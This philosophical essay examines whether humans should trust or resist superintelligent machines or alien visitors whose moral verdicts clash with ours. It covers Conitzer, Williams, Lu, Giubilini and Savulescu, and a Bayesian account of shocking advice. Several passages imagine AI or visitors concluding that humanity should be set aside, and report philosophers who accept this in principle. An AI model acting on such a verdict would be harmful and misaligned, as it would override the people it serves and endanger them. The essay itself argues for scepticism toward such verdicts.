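Even if, contrary to Dung's view, superintelligent machines would discover the correct values and act on them, human beings might not be safe. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) calls the assumption that we would be safe "illicitly anthropocentric". In trying to understand the universe, such machines might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. Machines that people had built to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside. The post adds that building friendly machines could make things worse. To help us reliably, a machine would need to understand from the inside what it is to have goals and to suffer, and this understanding might be what made it rational enough to discover that we don't matter.

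The post attributes to Kant the idea that rational beings will come to want the same things, which makes the worry look stronger than it is. Kant's law forbids treating rational beings merely as means, and human beings are rational, so machines that followed it could not simply disregard us. The worry is more serious if the correct values are facts about the universe that have nothing to do with rational agents, because it could then turn out that sofas matter and people do not.

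In a footnote to *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a similar question. Suppose the right thing for a superintelligence to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. Would we be willing to let it happen? But Conitzer also sees some comfort in moral realism. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to work them out, and if there are none, it has no such facts to guide it in situations our instructions don't cover.

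### Options and concepts beyond us

Conitzer's main concern is that our instructions would very quickly stop covering the machine's choices, because such a machine would have options that our concepts don't fit. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't imagine, so he asks how ants might instruct humans. In one of his stories, people faithfully serve the ants and enjoy killing anteaters for them. They soon discover that they can get more enjoyment by breeding anteaters on enormous farms and releasing them beside the ants' colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody can explain to them afterwards what went wrong.

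In another story, a council of people tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is any truth about whether ants would want this, since ants that understood it would no longer be much like ants. The robots might have a similar problem with us. They might protect sofas because they think we would want that if we had their concepts, but a person with those concepts might be too different from us for the claim to mean anything.

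Unlike ants, people can learn new concepts by talking and reading, so the comparison may exaggerate our limits. Conitzer replies that nobody can be confident that we could learn to understand everything important, and mentions that people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But physicists can state the theory, calculate with it and test the results. Quantum physics is therefore more like a proof that Lean has checked than like a farm that an ant can't comprehend. It shows that people can know a theory works without finding it intuitive, but it doesn't show that there are theories they couldn't even state.

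Nagel argued that there could be things we can never conceive, and Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to look for signs of them inside language models. Their September 2026 paper, *Xeno-Interpretability*, asks whether a model may use distinctions for which there is no adequate human concept. They write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can interpret, and ask whether the remainder, *M* \ *H*, contains anything.

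Pierucci and colleagues first point out that there are far more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. If a system can be in *N* different states, there are 2ᴺ ways to divide the states into two groups. With only 300 states, this gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ divisions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, and no system would use them. Since 300 pebbles can be divided in just as many ways, the calculation shows that alien concepts are possible, not that a model has any. They agree that only experiments can show whether it does.

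Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers have found mostly familiar concepts in language models partly because they searched for familiar ones. To find a model's representation of refusal or deception, a researcher has to start with the human idea. They propose starting instead with any pattern of activity that recurs in many contexts, changing it to see whether the model's behaviour changes in a regular way, and only then asking what it means. A pattern that passed these tests but fitted every human description badly would be a candidate for an unfamiliar concept. They imagine one that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end and doesn't, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. People might call this "a mistaken expectation", but the model might be tracking something more exact.

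All their examples are hypothetical. Even if researchers found such a pattern, it would probably show only that people currently lack the concept. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of an electromagnetic field, but students now learn it in a few months.

These methods could still be useful with the sofas. Researchers might find a pattern inside the robots that became active when they were near babies, sofas and certain bridges. If the researchers strengthened it, the robots might begin to protect armchairs as well, and if they suppressed it, the robots might let children jump on the sofas. The researchers could then predict and control what the robots protected without knowing what the pattern represented. They would still have no new reason to believe or deny that sofas deserved protection.

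## Benevolent visitors and machine advisers: what a moral clash would imply

People could probably switch off robots that began to protect sofas for reasons nobody could follow. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagines visitors from space who would be harder to dismiss. They are kind, reasonable, fairly good-looking by human standards, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

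Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators believe in moral principles that any reasonable being could share, and the visitors share them. Sharing principles doesn't yet commit the collaborators to much, because two species can agree on principles and still be unable to live together. Williams also imagines kindly visitors whose faces seem to seethe with worms and who would like to live very close to us. But if the two species are going to live together, and the visitors can show that our prejudices lead to injustice, the collaborators should agree to give up those prejudices.

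The visitors might then conclude from human history that our prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams doesn't claim that wise visitors would think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But collaborators who hesitated couldn't rule out that their hesitation was just another selfish prejudice. At that point, he thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

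### Loyalty to humanity

Williams clearly sympathizes with the resisters. He argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea people already use. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. Humans matter more to *us*, but they needn't matter more to the universe, which has no point of view. Williams thinks people who value rationality or self-awareness instead are in the same position, since those qualities also matter because we value them.

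Williams accepts that people can argue about the merits of group loyalty, which often comes with lies and violence. He denies only that loyalty to humanity needs a justification from outside human life. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, asks why loyalty to humanity should need no justification when other loyalties do. The notes also point out that someone can reject special treatment for humans from a human point of view. This seems right, since a woman can think a chimpanzee's pain matters as much as a man's without appealing to a standpoint outside human life.

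The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer have both replied to Williams, and Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends him against them. Savulescu compares loyalty to one's species with racism. Williams had noted that racists who have to justify themselves usually invent further reasons, such as lower intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to be a reason by itself. Savulescu answers that a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and never said the difference proved loyalty to humanity was not a prejudice. That is a fair defence of Williams, but it means the difference can't justify the loyalty.

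Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He says we wouldn't mind discovering that half of all people were made of silicon. Grau answers that we would go on calling them human, because the everyday idea of a human being isn't a biological one. But if that idea can include people made of silicon, it may depend mostly on a shared way of life. Visitors who lived among us for centuries might then count as "us", and loyalty to humanity would no longer give us a reason to resist them.

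Savulescu says that people could resist the visitors out of self-interest, even if they were morally required to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether someone who believes in universal principles could justify resistance *morally*. Singer answers that question. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find no alternative to removing us, but says that if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should overcome our tribal instinct and accept it.

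Williams's choice between loyalty and collaboration leaves out another reason to resist. Most people think it is wrong to kill someone who has done no harm, even to make the world better, and they would think the same if humans were killing the visitors. Kant's law would also forbid such killing. A resister can therefore object to the killing without special loyalty to humans. Loyalty would matter more if the visitors only asked us to stop having children. Nobody would die early, and someone who still thought humanity's end was a terrible loss would need a reason that applied to humanity in particular.

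Williams also has a more general argument against judging human life from outside. Utilitarians such as Singer often appeal to an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that taking on all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer protests that he has always counted happiness as well as suffering. Grau doubts that happiness would console an observer in such torment, and suggests that we should not trust the judgment of someone who could hardly stay sane. This is a good reason not to model a moral judge on someone who feels everyone's pain, but Williams's argument doesn't apply to an observer like Ingrid, the imaginary woman who knew all about suffering and felt nothing.

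Vojin Rakić goes further than Singer, arguing that if morally enhanced beings decided to obliterate ordinary people, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to go on living. This follows only if "morally enhanced" means that they could not be wrong about such a decision. In that case, we couldn't know that any actual beings were morally enhanced without first knowing whether they were right to obliterate us.

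### Who would be mistaken?

Suppose the visitors say that humanity ought to disappear and the resisters say that it ought not to. Whether one side must be mistaken depends on what moral judgments are. Relativism and expressivism give different answers from realism and constructivism. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgment depends on the standards of a culture or a person. Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as approval or a commitment to a plan, rather than describing a fact.

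| View | Who is mistaken? | What a resister can say |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | At least one side, whatever either of them thinks | The visitors have got the moral facts wrong |
| Relativism | Possibly neither | Removing us is wrong by our standards |
| Constructivism | At least one side, if all agents share the same basic commitments; otherwise possibly neither | Removing us conflicts with what every agent is committed to, or with what humans value |
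| Expressivism | No fact settles it apart from anyone's attitudes, but each side will call the other mistaken | "They are mistaken", which expresses her opposition to their plan |

On any of these views, the visitors might also be wrong about a non-moral question. They predict that our prejudices are incurable, and if that is false, their argument fails even by their own standards. On Street's version of constructivism, they would also be mistaken if removing us conflicted with something they valued more, such as fairness.

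### Lu's argument about the abler reasoner

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) imagines a similar clash with a superintelligence that reasons about morality better than any human, acts on principles it has worked out for itself, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Most people find its verdicts alien or incomprehensible. Lu thinks neither relativism nor realism, as they stand, would help us much.

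A relativist can treat the machine like a foreign culture, with its own values and ways of reasoning. Lu objects that this only describes the clash. According to Lu, relativists don't blame people from other cultures because they themselves would probably have reached the same verdicts if they had grown up there. But nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence, so relativism gives us no reason to regard its verdicts as justified. Relativism also offers no standard for deciding between the two sides when humanity's survival may be at stake.

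The point about imagination is not a serious problem for relativists. It may explain why some people find relativism attractive, but the theory is about what makes moral judgments true. A relativist can say that an intelligent bee's duty to kill her brothers is real by the standards of the hive, even if no human can imagine growing up in one.

Lu is right that relativism offers no neutral standard, but relativists can still use their own standards to decide what to do. If human standards condemn exterminating a species, a human relativist has a moral reason to resist, even though the machine's standards differ. It is harder to say which human standards count. Williams's collaborators and resisters are all human, and a relativist who tells each group to follow its own standards doesn't help them settle their dispute.

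Lu thinks realism has the opposite problem. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence is much more likely than we are to discover them, so realists seem to have to side with the machine. Lu considers this dangerous. The machine might pursue goals such as spreading intelligence or stabilising the galaxy, for reasons as far beyond us as our morality is beyond ants. Realism would offer little help to anyone who didn't want to trust the machine unquestioningly.

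Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because Lu's superintelligence outperforms every human at moral reasoning. We would have to find out whether an actual machine did, and Rini pointed out that we have no agreed list of right answers to check it against. Skill in mathematics or engineering would not be enough to show it. If Street is right, a machine that began with bad values could reason perfectly and still not correct them.

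Even a better moral reasoner can be wrong in a particular case. An accountant knows more about tax than her client, but if she tells him that he owes a hundred times what he has ever earned, he should suspect a mistake. We might reasonably respond in the same way to a verdict that humanity should disappear, especially if the visitors who reached it would gain the Earth as a result. The moral facts may also not support the visitors' verdict. Grau points out that if people have reasons that don't depend on what they want, these could include reasons for humans to care about humanity. Realism therefore supports siding with the more capable reasoner only if we have good grounds for thinking that it is more capable at ethics and isn't biased about the matter in dispute.

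Lu also thinks that the usual forms of expressivism fit machines badly, because a machine might make moral judgments without having emotions or desires to express. But Lu holds that any machine with an ethics of its own must have moral intentions, which Lu describes as commitments similar to plans. An expressivist who thinks that moral judgments express plans could therefore apply that view to such a machine.

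### An adviser that starts from the user's values

People will have to decide how far to trust machines about morality long before they meet a superintelligence or visitors from space. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software for people who often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who wants to recycle a paper cup may not know what it is made of or where the nearest bin's contents go, and someone who cares about hens can't tell from the picture on an egg box how the hens lived.

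The adviser would collect the facts, work out which option best met the user's principles, and perhaps rank the others. If she had never put her principles into words, it could ask what she thought right in various situations and derive rules from her answers. It could also take account of her partner's values when she was booking a restaurant for both of them. The model for the adviser is the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952, an earlier version of the impartial observer Williams attacked. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and judges consistently and without passion. It gives everyone the same answer, whereas the adviser's answers always have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

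Such an adviser might surprise its user, but she could usually find out why it gave the advice it did. Giubilini and Savulescu mention that in the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, although diseases that killed more people, such as malaria and tuberculosis, did not. An adviser could tell a minister who opposed needless restrictions on liberty that he was about to impose one because the disease was unfamiliar. He might be annoyed, but he would recognise the principle as his own. Because the adviser works from its user's principles, it would help the resisters in Williams's scenario as readily as the collaborators. Savulescu thinks that loyalty to one's species is arbitrary, but his adviser would help a user who felt that loyalty to act on it.

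Giubilini and Savulescu argue that emotions matter in moral judgment because of the functions they serve for people, and that a software adviser could serve those functions better. Fear, for example, alerts people to danger but also makes the danger seem more likely than it is. Their claim about software is plausible for warning people about risks. It is less plausible for deciding what is worth caring about, but the adviser leaves that decision to the user, who has feelings.

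A different kind of adviser would claim to correct the user's values. It might tell her that the suffering of hens doesn't matter, or that it matters far more than she supposes. She couldn't test this advice against her values, because the adviser disputes them. In practice, the two kinds of adviser would overlap. Even the modest adviser needs some way of weighing a user's values when they conflict. It might also gradually change what she valued by suggesting ethical options she hadn't considered. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this as moral development. The user would be wise to notice when it was happening, since she could no longer check the advice against the values she began with.

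### What a shocking verdict tells us

Suppose we have used a corrective adviser for some time and are 90 per cent confident that it is sound, meaning that it generally judges better than we do. That much confidence would be too high for the inconsistent chatbots in earlier experiments. We expect a sound adviser to shock us in 2 per cent of cases and a faulty one in 40 per cent. The adviser then gives a verdict that shocks us.

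If 1,000 such advisers, 900 sound and 100 faulty, each judged one case, the sound advisers would give 18 shocking verdicts (2 per cent of 900) and the faulty ones would give 40. Only 18 of the 58 advisers that shocked us would be sound, so when an adviser shocks us, our confidence that it is sound should fall from 90 per cent to about 31 per cent.

This result depends on the assumption that a sound adviser would seldom shock us, which is reasonable only if human morality is mostly right. Someone who thought human morality badly mistaken might expect a sound adviser to shock us in 20 per cent of cases. Then 180 sound advisers and 40 faulty ones would give shocking verdicts, and confidence would fall only to 180 / 220, or about 82 per cent. In general, if *s* is the chance that a sound adviser would shock us, our confidence after one shocking verdict should be

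0.9*s* / (0.9*s* + 0.1 × 0.4).

| How often a sound adviser would shock us | Confidence after one shock | Confidence after two shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 31 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 82 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

The last column assumes that the two shocks are independent. If both came from the same unfamiliar principle, we would learn less from the second. In the bottom row, a sound adviser is as likely to shock us as a faulty one, so the shocks are no evidence of whether the adviser is sound. Someone who expected sound advisers to shock us more often than faulty ones would trust an adviser *more* after a shock, and would grow suspicious of one that always agreed with people.

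How far we should trust the adviser therefore depends on how far we trust ourselves. Two people who begin with the same confidence in it can hear the same verdict and reasonably reach very different conclusions. Someone who is undecided about human morality will learn about both the adviser and human morality. If she thinks that 2 per cent and 20 per cent are equally likely to be the right figure, one shocking verdict should lower her confidence in the adviser to about 71 per cent and raise her confidence that human morality is badly mistaken from 50 per cent to about 79 per cent.

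The calculation doesn't determine which figure we should choose. A slave owner in 1800 who was satisfied with his own morality would have chosen a low one. If an adviser had told him to free his slaves, he would have concluded that the adviser was probably faulty. His arithmetic would have been correct, but he would have trusted himself far too much. His example is a good reason to choose a higher figure than feels natural. But we can use it only because we are confident that slavery is wrong, so we are still relying on our own moral judgment to decide how much to distrust it.

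Some shocking verdicts should also make us doubt an adviser more than others. Someone who thinks human morality is badly wrong might expect a sound adviser to tell us to stop eating meat, but not to recommend the end of humanity. Suppose a sound adviser would recommend ending humanity in 1 case in 10,000, and a faulty adviser in 1 in 100. If we were 90 per cent confident that an adviser was sound, that recommendation should lower our confidence to about 8 per cent. A collaborator who was very unsure of human morality could therefore still doubt Williams's visitors if they recommended the end of humanity. And since even a sound adviser makes mistakes, we should be less confident that any single verdict is right than that the adviser is sound.

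### Acting on a verdict one doesn't understand

Sometimes we should believe an adviser whose reasons we can't follow. Suppose Clara is about to sell a field she inherited. An adviser with an excellent record tells her that selling it would be gravely wrong, but the explanation makes no sense to her. She trusts the adviser and keeps the field, and the adviser is right.

Clara has done the right thing, but she lacks what Hills calls moral understanding. She can't tell whether it would also be wrong to rent the field out, or whether her brother may sell the one next to it. When the disappointed buyer asks why she has changed her mind, she can only refer him to the adviser. She deserves some credit for wanting to avoid doing wrong, but she didn't act on the reason selling was wrong, because she doesn't know it. If she relies on the adviser for years, she may also become worse at judging for herself,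 for lack of practice.

These are real losses, but they are mostly Clara's. Suppose the sale would ruin a family in a way she can't foresee. The family would much rather she kept the field without understanding why than sold it after thinking it through for herself. If she insisted on understanding first, she would be putting the quality of her own moral thinking above their safety. Avoiding a grave wrong seems more important here, particularly as she loses little by keeping the field. She can also keep asking for an explanation, and may one day understand it.

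The same concern can be a reason not to defer. If the adviser told Clara to burn down the family's house, for reasons that made no more sense to her, she would risk doing a grave wrong by obeying. The adviser would need a far better record to justify burning the house than to justify keeping a field. Someone who, without understanding why, helped Williams's visitors remove humanity would take the same kind of risk with everyone's life, and nobody could undo the result if the visitors were wrong.
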